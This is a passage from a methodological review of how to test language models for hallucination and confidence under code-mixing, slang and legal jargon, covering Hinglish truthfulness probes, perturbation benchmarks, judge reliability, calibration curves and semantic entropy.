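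The choice of baseline matters even more in Singh's *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026). Singh gave three small open models from 2024 a passage and a question about it, in English, Hindi or Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). He considered an answer "faithful" if it shared enough words with the reference answer, and a hallucination otherwise.

| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
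|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

Llama scores 62 points lower in Hinglish than in English, but the same in Hinglish as in Hindi. Qwen does slightly better in Hinglish than in Hindi. Singh correctly concludes from these figures that the gap is mainly between English and Hindi, though there are reasons to doubt its size.

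The Hinglish is also close to Hindi, so similar scores in the two are not surprising. Singh aimed to replace 40% of the Hindi content words with English ones from a bilingual dictionary, and left all the grammatical words in Hindi. The Hindi word *kal* can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", but word-by-word replacement can't use context and may give the wrong one. This method also leaves out the varied spellings and personal mixing habits of real Hinglish.

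The English questions don't fully match the others. There are 1,190 in English and 2,242 each in Hindi and Hinglish. The Hindi set combines translations of the English questions with about 1,050 questions from another benchmark, which may be harder.

This can explain only part of the gap. Llama gave about 543 faithful answers in Hindi. Even if all of them were answers to the 1,190 questions that also exist in English, its rate of faithful answers on those questions would be 46%, still 40 points below its English score.

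### Correct answers marked wrong

A more serious problem is the grading. Singh used a word-overlap score called F1, and required at least 0.5:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference answer)

A correct English answer shares no words with a Hindi reference answer, just as "seis años" shares none with "six years", so its F1 is 0 and it counts as a hallucination. The models' instructions and the prompt's final cue, "Answer:", were in English, and nothing specified which language to use.

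Scoring in Hinglish can also penalize correct answers. Singh describes swapping words in the passages and questions, but not in the reference answers. If a passage now has "years" in place of the Hindi word *saal*, a model that copies the phrase exactly can lose marks because the reference answer may still contain *saal*.

Singh acknowledges that scoring by word overlap can penalise correct answers, but expects the effect to be similar in all three languages. That may be roughly true of Hindi and Hinglish, but is much less likely for English, where the instructions, passage, question and reference answer are all in one language.

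Tests by a separate group suggest that small models read Hindi better than these rates imply. *INDIC QA BENCHMARK* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of about 0.47 on questions about Hindi passages. An average F1 isn't directly comparable with the share of answers scoring above 0.5, but a model that gets three-quarters of such questions wrong would be unlikely to average 0.47.

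The gap between English and Hindi also varies greatly from model to model. *IndicGenBench* (2024) gives scores on XQuAD, the benchmark that supplied Singh's English questions. Gemma 7B scored 45.7 in English and 49.4 in Hindi, and GPT-4 scored 64.8 and 63.1. LLaMA-65B, which is older and larger than Gemma 7B, fell from 62.0 in English to 25.3 in Hindi. A model can therefore do much worse in Hindi, but a small model doesn't necessarily do so.

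### Answers in an unexpected language

Current models often reply to mixed-language questions in a language the user didn't expect. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that mix Korean and English. One question is about why to do a warm-up set before the main exercise, and is written in English except for "warm-up set" and "exercise", which are in Korean. Native speakers judged which language the reply should be in, and expected English for questions like this one.

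GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, replied mainly in English less than a quarter of the time when asked English questions that contained Korean nouns. When asked Korean questions that contained English nouns, they replied in Korean over 99% of the time. GPT-5.1 did even worse on English questions when the nouns were Chinese, replying in English only 8.8% of the time.

When told explicitly which language to use, as in "Respond in Korean", the models almost always complied. A general rule to reply in the language that supplied the grammar was less reliable. With that rule in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on the English questions rose from 22% to 96%, but GPT-5.1 reached only 41%, and Qwen 2.5 fell from 75% to 26%.

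People rarely tell a model which language to reply in. They did so in only 45 of the 335 real conversations in Korean and English that Oh and colleagues examined. An exact-match test that also leaves the reply language unspecified may therefore measure language choice as well as factual accuracy.

This evidence doesn't prove that Singh's models answered in English. The models in the Korean study tended to use the language that wasn't English. But they were also more likely to use the language of the last word in the prompt, and in the Hinglish study that word was "Answer". The Korean study tested no model smaller than 32 billion parameters, and a smaller one with weak Hindi may be more likely to answer in English. Running a language-identification program on Singh's saved responses would take minutes and could settle the question.

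### Reading correctness from activations

Singh's main aim was to find out whether a hallucination detector made for one language still works on Hinglish. The detector is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The probe takes one such list, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and calculates:

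score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Singh chose the weights *w* and the constant *b* by giving a fitting program thousands of lists from answers already labelled faithful or hallucinated. The program looks for weights that give faithful answers high scores and hallucinated answers low ones. It doesn't change the language model. He tried every layer, both just before the model began its answer and at the end.

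A probe needs access to the activations, so outsiders can use one on open models but not on closed ones such as GPT-5.1. They can measure stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers on both.

Singh measured the probes by AUROC, which here is how often a probe scores a faithful answer above a hallucinated one. For example, two faithful answers and three hallucinated ones make six pairs. A probe that ranks five of them correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83.

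He trained probes on English or Hindi and tested them on Hinglish:

| Model | English-trained, before answer | Hindi-trained, before answer | English-trained, after answer | Hindi-trained, after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.876 | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.964 |

All of these are high, and Singh concludes that the signal of truthfulness survives code-mixing well. The Hindi-trained probe did better in all six comparisons. He hypothesizes that this is because his Hinglish keeps the script and grammar of Hindi.

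Another explanation is that the Hindi-trained probes had already seen the test questions in Hindi. Singh made every Hinglish question from a Hindi one and trained these probes on all the Hindi data, so a probe could learn that questions about a certain passage are easy and use this when the same passage appeared in Hinglish. When he trained and tested probes on Hinglish alone, he kept the training and test items separate. This difference may be why four of the six Hindi-trained probes beat the probes trained on Hinglish. He could have avoided the problem by keeping all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set.

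The highest AUROC, Mistral's 0.991, is also the least certain, because under 1% of its 2,242 Hinglish answers (at most 22) counted as faithful. Moving one of those answers from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by at least 0.045.

### What the probes may detect

The English-trained probes were better at judging Hinglish answers than English ones, although a probe would normally do best on the kind of text it was trained on. Before the answer, they scored 0.755 to 0.771 on English and 0.876 to 0.917 on Hinglish. After the answer, they scored 0.811 to 0.894 on English and 0.924 to 0.939 on Hinglish.

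The models may have handled Hinglish so badly that their failures were easy to detect, which is close to Singh's own explanation. A probe trained to predict word overlap with the reference answer could also do well by detecting long answers, whether or not they are true. If the reference answer is "six years", the reply "You have six years to sue under English contract law" has an F1 of only 0.33.

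*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much this kind of label can inflate a detector's score. It covers two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with English questions and a similar word-overlap measure. One detector, which uses the probability the model gave to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral on a set of Google search questions when answers were graded by word overlap, but 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini graded them by meaning. For Llama on the same questions, the figure fell only from 0.709 to 0.700. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as some of the sophisticated detectors. None of the detectors was a trained probe, so the size of the drop may not apply to Singh's results.

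A Hindi-trained probe could also learn to detect the language of the answer. Suppose every answer marked faithful is in Hindi and 90% of those marked as hallucinations are in English. If a detector used only the language to compare each faithful answer with each hallucinated one, it would rank 90% of the pairs correctly and tie on the rest. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.95, about the same as the real probes achieved. Testing the probe before the answer begins doesn't rule this out, because the model's activations may already indicate which language it is about to use.

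The English-trained probes probably couldn't have learned this directly, since nearly all their training answers would have been in English. Their scores of 0.876 to 0.939 are therefore better evidence that something related to correctness carries over, although answer length could still affect them.

Recalculating the AUROC using only the answers written in Hindi would remove the effect of language. If a bilingual person also regraded those answers by meaning and the AUROC stayed near 0.95, the evidence that the probes detect errors in Hinglish would be much stronger.

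## Building matched questions and grading the answers

A test of unusual wording has to vary two things separately: how well known the fact is, and how the question is worded. The simplest design has four cells. In this example the rare wording is slang, and both facts come from English law:

| | Common wording | Rare wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common fact (six years) | "In England, how many years do I have to sue someone who broke an ordinary contract with me?" | "Bloke in England stiffed me on an ordinary contract. How many years have I got to drag him to court?" |
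| Rare fact (two years) | "Another driver and I damaged a wall in England, and I paid for all of it. How many years do I have to sue him for his share?" | "Me and another driver wrecked a wall in England and I coughed up for the lot. How many years have I got to drag him to court for his whack?" |

The two questions in each row are about the same fact, so comparing them isolates the effect of wording. Suppose a model answers several hundred questions of each kind, and slang lowers its accuracy from 90% to 84% on common facts and from 50% to 38% on rare ones. The drop of 6 points for common facts and 12 for rare ones would suggest that slang does more harm when a fact is already hard to recall.

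### People, rules and models as rewriters

People who speak a dialect or mix languages every day write the most natural versions of a question. But hiring them takes time and money, and they may drop a detail or change several things at once. When speakers of African American English rewrote problems for Lin and colleagues, they changed idioms as well as grammar, so the test could not show which change lowered accuracy.

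Rule-based programs such as Multi-VALUE allow a tester to measure one grammatical feature at a time, but their mistakes add up.

A language model can rewrite questions cheaply and fluently, but it can also alter a question without any sign. When Winata and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rewrite questions, it sometimes answered them instead.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a free tool that combines rules and models. Each request makes one of 68 possible changes to a text, one of which is to shift it into a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike register. A tester could put the same plain question into all five registers, though the casual version may not contain slang. A model writes these versions, so repeating a request may produce different text, and the tester needs to save and check every version.

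Tran checked whether the changes preserved meaning on only six inputs, using another model as the judge. This check was not enough, because in one published example the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", a question whose answer is unlikely to be "Paris".

### Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made a more serious attempt to check meaning. They count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps everything needed to reach it. This definition suits matched questions because it allows tone and style to vary.

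The researchers examined the four kinds of change most likely to damage the questions: typos, dropped function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and found that five had lost crucial information, so the paper reports that 99.8% preserved it. Three experts also labelled a smaller sample.

The true figure is probably lower. The experts agreed with one another on only 89% of the questions, so between them they must have flagged several per cent as damaged. They agreed with GPT-5 on 94%. If GPT-5 also flagged almost nothing in that sample, nearly all the disagreements with it were over questions that the experts considered damaged and GPT-5 did not.

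The researchers tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the changes in accuracy for four of the models, in percentage points. The last column gives the worst result from three kinds of paraphrase, all written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Original score | Typos | Spaces around punctuation | Quotation marks at both ends | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
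| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −9.3 | −3.7 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −1.1 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any of the eight models except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. The second possibility matters for slang and dialect tests, because a model asked to write slang might also clarify a confusing question and so hide part of the loss in accuracy.

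GPT-5 lost 5.7 points after rewording, but it also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra space around punctuation, so the rewording itself may account for only about 2 points.

The paper's headline loss of up to about 21% appears to be Llama 3.1 8B's 21.6-point fall when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. That fall halved the model's score. When the prompt had both the quotation marks and worked examples, the model scored 10.7%, well below random guessing, so it was probably failing to answer in the required format rather than getting the facts wrong.

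Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording. Let *p* be the share of versions of one question that the model answers correctly:

- variance from wording = the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all questions
- variance from difficulty = the variance of *p* between questions
- brittleness = variance from wording / (variance from wording + variance from difficulty)

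Suppose a model correctly answers every version of one question and half the versions of another. The variance from wording is (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125 and the variance from difficulty is 0.0625, so brittleness is 67%.

Brittleness was roughly 50% for most of the open models and over 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers asked each version of a question only once and could not separate that effect from ordinary randomness. Asking the same version several times would separate them.

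### Legal edits that change the answer

Paraphrasing is riskier in law because words that look like synonyms can lead to different answers. A tax deduction reduces taxable income, while a credit reduces the tax itself. For a person taxed at 20%, a $1,000 deduction saves $200 and a $1,000 credit saves $1,000. A rewriter who swapped the words would make the reference answer wrong.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict rule against such swaps. The paper uses a model to write near-copies of US tax questions for a quiz that tests whether models have memorised the originals. The rewriting model must keep terms of art, which are words with a settled legal meaning, including "dependent", "deduction", "credit" and "gross income". It must also keep any word it is not completely sure is an ordinary one, as well as dates, amounts, section numbers and words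 such as "not", "shall" and "must".

Even this careful list allows a risky swap, from "had no income" to "earned no income". US tax law treats earned income, such as wages, differently from interest and dividends. Someone with a savings account could therefore have interest income but no earned income.

The rule also can't apply unchanged to a test of legal vocabulary, because such a test has to replace the term of art. It is safer to replace the term with its definition than with a near-synonym. "Can I get rescission?" could become "Can I undo the contract, so that we both give back what we received?" A lawyer could then answer each version without seeing the reference answer, and the tester would keep only the sets in which the lawyer gives every version the same answer.

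Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested 12 models on tax cases that GPT-5.2 had paraphrased, with the statutes in the prompt. Paraphrasing lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 88.8% to 88.2%. When they changed the numbers in the cases on another set of questions, accuracy fell much more, from 93.2% to 83.3%. The new questions may have been harder, because the false claims in them were only 1–5% away from the correct amount.

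A model can also look robust to wording by paying too little attention to it. If it answers "six years" to every question about an English contract, it will score perfectly on a set where the answer is always six years. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, address this problem by including two kinds of edit to criminal cases from China. Some should change the outcome, such as making an intentional act negligent. Others should not, such as changing the defendant's gender or rewording the facts. For each kind they define a score:

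- invariance = the share of irrelevant edits after which the model's answer stays the same
- change alignment = the share of relevant edits after which its answer changes

A model could score well on the second measure by changing its answer to another wrong one, so the grader also needs to check whether the new answer is correct.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for change alignment and 0.06 for invariance. The invariance test used additions designed to mislead, such as false legal authorities and instructions to reach a certain verdict, so its score is not evidence about ordinary paraphrase. The model also had to name a set of statutes, and adding or removing even one probably counted as a change.

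In the contract example, changing "an ordinary contract" to "a contract made as a deed" should change the answer from six years to twelve, whether the question is in plain English or slang.

### Control questions

Four further versions of a question help to show why a model got it wrong.

**An ordinary paraphrase** stays in standard English but changes about as many words as the slang version does. As in a dialect test, only the accuracy lost on the slang version beyond the loss on the paraphrase can be attributed to slang. The same person or model should write both versions, so that the writer's habits affect them equally.

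A question that mixes Spanish and English needs both a fully English version and a fully Spanish one. Without the Spanish version, a model's weak Spanish could be mistaken for trouble with code-switching.

The tester adds a short glossary note to the question, such as "'stiffed' means 'cheated out of money'". If accuracy recovers, the model probably had trouble with the word. The plain version of the question should include the same note, because the note might help the model answer in some way other than explaining the word.

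When a question uses **an invented term**, the model should respond that it doesn't recognise the term. A model that always makes up a meaning for an unfamiliar word will fail these questions, even if it does well on real slang.

The clearest evidence on what makes invented terms convincing comes from programming. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 requests, nearly all impossible to fulfil as written. Some asked for code that used a nonexistent package (ready-made code that programmers install). Models invented details for nonexistent packages on npm, the main public collection for JavaScript, in 94% of responses. When the request misspelled the name of a real package, models invented details in only 14% of responses and usually corrected the name.

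One request named "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that has never existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip, and 15 of the other 16 models also failed. The npm result is based on only 12 requests. Even models with at least 80 billion parameters invented details for 85% of the fake npm and Rust packages.

A model can catch a misspelled name more easily than a plausible fake, because the misspelling looks wrong and resembles something the model has learned. If legal terms work the same way, models would usually correct "repelvin" to "replevin" (an action to recover goods) but would explain a convincing fake as if it were real. This comparison appears to be untested in law and slang, so the 94% and 14% figures can't be assumed to apply there. Jung and Gonen's fake legal terms would be a good starting point for a test.

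Questions about invented terms need matched controls, as questions with false premises do. Dasu and colleagues added 91 requests that could be met but differed only slightly from the impossible ones. The models wrongly refused once in 1,547 responses to these requests. A legal test could pair each invented term with an equally obscure real one.

### Correct, wrong and abstained

The grader should record correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a single accuracy score counts an abstention the same as a confident error. Responses with no readable answer need their own category. Dasu and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, often labelled an empty response as a refusal, so they sorted such responses by a fixed rule before the judging step.

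Graders also need a rule for hedged answers. If a model replies, "I'm not certain, but I think it's five years", and the correct answer is different, the reply is still wrong, though not confident. Dasu and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it warned that a package might not exist and then used it anyway. Such responses made up 19% of the hallucinations, while 66% carried no warning. For factual questions, the grader can mark the answer as wrong and record the hedge separately.

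The list of accepted answers should include every reasonable form in every language the question uses, such as "six years", "6 years", "seis años" and "72 months". A tester can reduce this variation by specifying the language of the reply, as long as every version of the question includes the same instruction.

### Grading each claim in a legal answer

Long legal answers can be right on the main point and wrong on a detail. Suppose a model replies: "You have six years under section 5 of the Limitation Act 1980, starting from the day you signed." The period and the section are correct, but the six years start from the breach of contract. A grader who looks only for "six years" will miss this error, which could mislead the user about the deadline.

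Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, give useful labels for grading individual claims. A claim is supported if the source backs it, refuted if the source contradicts it, and not found if the source doesn't settle it. They used a model to write 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. Many of the false claims differ from a true one by a word or two, such as "reversed" instead of "affirmed", or "admissible regardless of" instead of "admissible if".

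They then tested how accurately seven models labeled the claims when given the full decision. The best reached 97%. Models were worse at detecting missing support than contradictions, and did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the decision never cited. A model that grades legal answers is therefore most likely to miss invented precedents, which are the errors it most needs to catch.

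Even 97% accuracy may be too low for long answers. In the test by Das and colleagues, GPT-5's answers to GDPR questions averaged about 18 claims with one of the search methods. If a judge labels each claim correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error in 42% of 18-claim answers (1 − 0.97¹⁸). Real claims may be easier to judge than ones written to deceive, but a person should still review the claims that decide an answer's grade.

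### Checking the judge

Dasu and colleagues labelled 138 responses by hand and compared the results with their judge's labels. The two agreed on 94%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three labels were about equally common, so chance agreement was only 33%, and kappa was (0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.91. The 94% agreement in *Brittlebench* is much weaker evidence of a reliable judge, because nearly all the questions there fell into one category. A judge that never flagged a problem could have agreed about as often, with a kappa of zero.

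Dasu's group may have overstated the agreement somewhat. They labelled the responses without seeing the judge's labels, but then re-examined every disagreement and reported only the final figure. It would be safer for another person to settle the disagreements without knowing which label came from the model.

The judge was much less reliable at classifying how the models failed. Among 42 responses that both sides considered hallucinations, they agreed only 67% of the time on whether the response was confident, hedged or wrong in some other way. A count of confident errors therefore needs more human checking than a count of wrong answers.

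The sample that people check should include responses to every kind of wording. A judge that has trouble with slang or mixed language may mark good answers to those questions as wrong, which would look like a loss of accuracy in the model being tested. Showing the judge the plain version of each question, whichever version the model answered, reduces that risk. The judge still has to read the reply, so a bilingual person should check a sample of the mixed-language replies.

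## Finding the point where accuracy fails and confidence does not

A tester can arrange questions from ordinary to very unusual wording and plot the model's accuracy and confidence at each step. The plot shows how unusual the wording has to be before the answers become unreliable, and whether confidence falls at the same point. Scoring matched questions without this ordering shows only whether slang or legal jargon lowers accuracy.

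### Choosing a scale

The tester has to place each question on the scale before asking the model anything. If "hard wording" simply meant wording that the model got wrong, accuracy would fall along the scale by definition. Three measures avoid this problem:

- word frequency, or how often the key word appears in a large collection of text
- perplexity under a reference model, which is a separate model that nobody is testing
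- mixing density, such as the Code-Mixing Index or the number of switches per sentence

Each scale suits some kinds of wording better than others. Frequency makes sense for Latin terms, but not for words like "Trademarks", which are common and still mislead models. Perplexity rises with every edit to a sentence, so the tester should change about the same number of words at each step. On any scale, the facts should be about equally well known at every step, or the curve will reflect rare facts as well as rare wording.

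### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester asks 100 questions at each of five levels of word rarity. Let *r* be the number of tenfold steps in rarity, so the key words at *r* = 1 are ten times rarer than those at *r* = 0, and those at *r* = 2 are 100 times rarer.

A logistic curve is the usual choice for data of this kind. It works with log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. Log-odds of 0 mean 50% accuracy, and log-odds of 3 mean about 20 right answers for every wrong one. The curve assumes that each step changes the log-odds by the same amount. A fitting program finds the starting value and slope that make the observed answers most probable, and here it finds:

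- log-odds = 3 − *r*
- accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(3 − *r*))

The model says it is 90% confident at every level.

| *r* | Rarity of the key word | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting level | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| 1 | 10 times rarer | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
| 2 | 100 times rarer | 73% | 90% | 17 points |
| 3 | 1,000 times rarer | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
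| 4 | 10,000 times rarer | 27% | 90% | 63 points |

Suppose the tester decided in advance that accuracy below 80% is unacceptable. Accuracy of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which the curve reaches at *r* = 1.6, where words are about 40 times rarer than at the start. The gap between confidence and accuracy passes 20 points when accuracy drops below 70%, at *r* = 2.15. Beyond that, a user who trusts the model's confidence will be badly misled, because confidence has not fallen along with accuracy and so gives no warning.

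The margin of error for a single level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. With 100 questions and 50% accuracy, that is 10 percentage points either way, so the true figure could easily be 42% or 58%. The boundary is more certain because the curve is fitted to all 500 answers. If the answers are independent, the boundary's margin of error is about 0.3 steps, which puts it somewhere between 20 and 80 times rarer than the starting level.

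A plain logistic curve falls towards zero, which is wrong for multiple choice. Researchers who study perception handle this with a guess rate and a lapse rate, as in the model of people's yes-or-no responses in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026). For test questions, the same idea gives:

accuracy = guess rate + (1 − guess rate − lapse rate) × logistic curve

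The lapse rate covers errors on easy questions, such as a response in the wrong format. If the invented test had four answer options and the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, correct guesses alone would raise accuracy at *r* = 4 from 27% to 45% and move the 80% boundary from 1.6 to 2.0.

### Testing a single change of wording

Sometimes a tester only wants to know whether slang lowers accuracy at all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers the same 400 questions in plain English and in slang. It gets 40 of them right in plain English but wrong in slang, and 16 wrong in plain English but right in slang. The net loss is 24 questions, or 6 percentage points.

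Some answers would change even if slang had no effect, because models are partly random. But the 56 changes should then split about evenly, 28 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

χ² = (40 − 16)² / (40 + 16) = 10.3

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.001, so a split this uneven would be very unlikely if slang made no difference. The calculation doesn't use the 344 pairs that didn't change. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would waste information. If accuracy had fallen from 80% to 74%, it would give a larger *p*-value of about 0.04.

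The test also works on published counts. Wu and Xiao found that having DeepSeek V4 Flash write its own explanation of a term fixed 86 errors but made 79 right answers wrong. That gives a χ² of 0.3 and a *p* of about 0.6, so there is no real evidence that the explanations changed accuracy.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but ten questions about the word "stiffed" are not, because a model that misreads it once will probably misread it again. Wu and Xiao resample whole terms instead of single questions to handle a similar problem in their confidence intervals. Even with a low *p*-value, an ordinary paraphrase is still needed as a control.

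### Four measures of confidence

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times how long someone in England has to sue over an ordinary contract. It answers "six years" five times, "five years" three times and "three years" twice.

The simplest measure is **stated confidence**, which means asking the model how sure it is. This works on any model, but the number is itself generated text. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence on 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that it hardly depended on what the model had answered. A model like that would be about as sure of "five years" as of "six years". On two sets of questions, with confidence scored from 0 to 1, the scores for answers with different meanings differed by only 0.03 to 0.07 more than the scores for answers with the same meaning.

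**Token probability** estimates a model's confidence from the probability it gave each token it wrote. The tester averages the logarithms of these probabilities and takes the exponential of the result. An answer with three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, scores 0.71. Developers of closed models don't always reveal these probabilities. The score can also be low when the model is only unsure whether to write "six years" or "6 years".

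**Agreement** is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, here 50%.

**Semantic entropy** also uses repeated answers, but takes account of how the rest are spread. The tester first groups the answers by meaning. In the method described in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), two answers go into the same group only if a separate model judges that each implies the other. If *q* is the share of answers in each group, then:

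semantic entropy = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*

For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. With five answers, the highest possible value is 2.32 bits, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out.

### When a model repeats the same error

If the model outputs "five years" all ten times, agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero, just as they would be if it had output "six years" all ten times. Token probability could still be low in principle, since a model can produce the same answer each time without assigning its words a high probability. Stated confidence could also be low, but in practice neither measure is a dependable warning.

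Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much error detection depends on whether a model repeats the same error. They gave science and trivia questions to four open models from 2024, and collected 15 further answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. The table shows the range of AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, across the models and the two sets of questions. In the last row, the signal is the probability the model gives to "True" when it judges its own answer.

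| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's check of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy's poor result was almost inevitable, because the researchers defined repeated errors as those with no variation in meaning. The results for the other two signals are more informative, because the definition did not guarantee that they would do badly.

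Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors on the science questions, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that holds for newer models, asking a question repeatedly will miss a growing share of their errors.

Models can be confidently wrong when they repeat common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.58. Models can also be confidently wrong about which sense of a word is meant. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), a small model misclassified "bug" in a passage about software, with low entropy.

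Rewording the question each time is a better check than repeating it verbatim. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses 30 paraphrases of each question, which separates errors that some wording corrects from errors that persist in all 30. But no paraphrase of the clause about "Trademarks" will give a model the contract's narrow definition of the word.

A second model may help, depending on the cause of the error. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time. But in Wu and Xiao's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed on most of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Wu and Xiao counted any wrong answer to the same question, even if the two models' answers differed. Still, it makes sense that models would get different facts wrong but make the same mistake when they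 take a word in its ordinary meaning.

### Calibration in each region

A model can look well calibrated overall but be badly overconfident on unusual questions. In the worked example, suppose 80% of users' questions have *r* = 0 and 20% have *r* = 3. Overall accuracy is 86% and stated confidence is 90%, a gap of only 4 points, but the gap on the *r* = 3 questions is 40 points. The tester therefore has to calculate calibration error separately for each region of the map.

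In Xia and colleagues' results, the calibration error of stated confidence varied widely between sets of questions. Averaged across their models, it was 0.15 on the science questions in SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works.

Calibration error alone isn't enough to judge a confidence measure. The calibration error of token probability rose from 0.08 on SciQ to 0.39 on PopQA, but its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, improved from 0.68 to 0.84. Token probability was far too high on PopQA, but a tester could correct the scale with a sample of graded answers. Stated confidence would be harder to correct, because its AUROC was only about 0.65 on both sets.

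Another useful plot shows the error rate against the share of questions answered. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Here is an invented example with 100 questions of each kind:

| Questions answered | Error rate, plain English | Error rate, slang |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 50 | 4% | 20% |
| Most confident 80 | 10% | 25% |
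| All 100 | 18% | 30% |

When a model declines the half of the plain-English questions it is least confident about, it avoids most of its errors. Doing the same with slang questions helps much less, because many of the errors are among the model's most confident answers. Most systems would apply one confidence cut-off to both kinds of question, so the tester should also record how many questions of each kind pass it.

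*Peeking Inside LLMs* (Santra, Datta and Ghosh, 2026) gives two points on a curve like this for a legal task. Llama-8b predicted bail decisions in Indian cases with 54.84% accuracy, barely better than chance. The researchers trained a detector on the model's activations and had the system answer "not sure" when the detector flagged an answer as unreliable. Accuracy on the remaining cases was 84.52%.

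The system probably achieved this gain by leaving many cases unanswered. When it reversed the distrusted answers instead of withholding them, accuracy was 74.85%. If the same detector produced both results, the arithmetic implies that the system answered only about 43% of the cases when it withheld distrusted answers, which is easy to miss from the 84.52% accuracy figure alone.

### Do these signals survive unusual wording?

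In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy and uncertainty together in seven models (GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five small open models). They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions from MMLU, GSM8K (school maths) and ARC-Easy (elementary science). The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), or an insult at one of three levels of severity.

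Accuracy fell in all seven models after a random word, though the drop was not significant in one. It fell from 64.7% to 60.3% in GPT-5-nano and from 59.1% to 45.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy was also slightly lower with stronger insults on all three sets of questions.

For the open models, the researchers could also measure entropy, or how widely a model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy rose with the strength of the insult, so these models became less certain as they became less accurate, which makes entropy a useful but weak warning of errors.

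The models were less accurate on all three sets when the correct answer was rare. Entropy was higher for rare answers on ARC-Easy and MMLU but lower on GSM8K, so on the maths problems the models tended to be wrong more often yet less uncertain when the right answer was an uncommon number.

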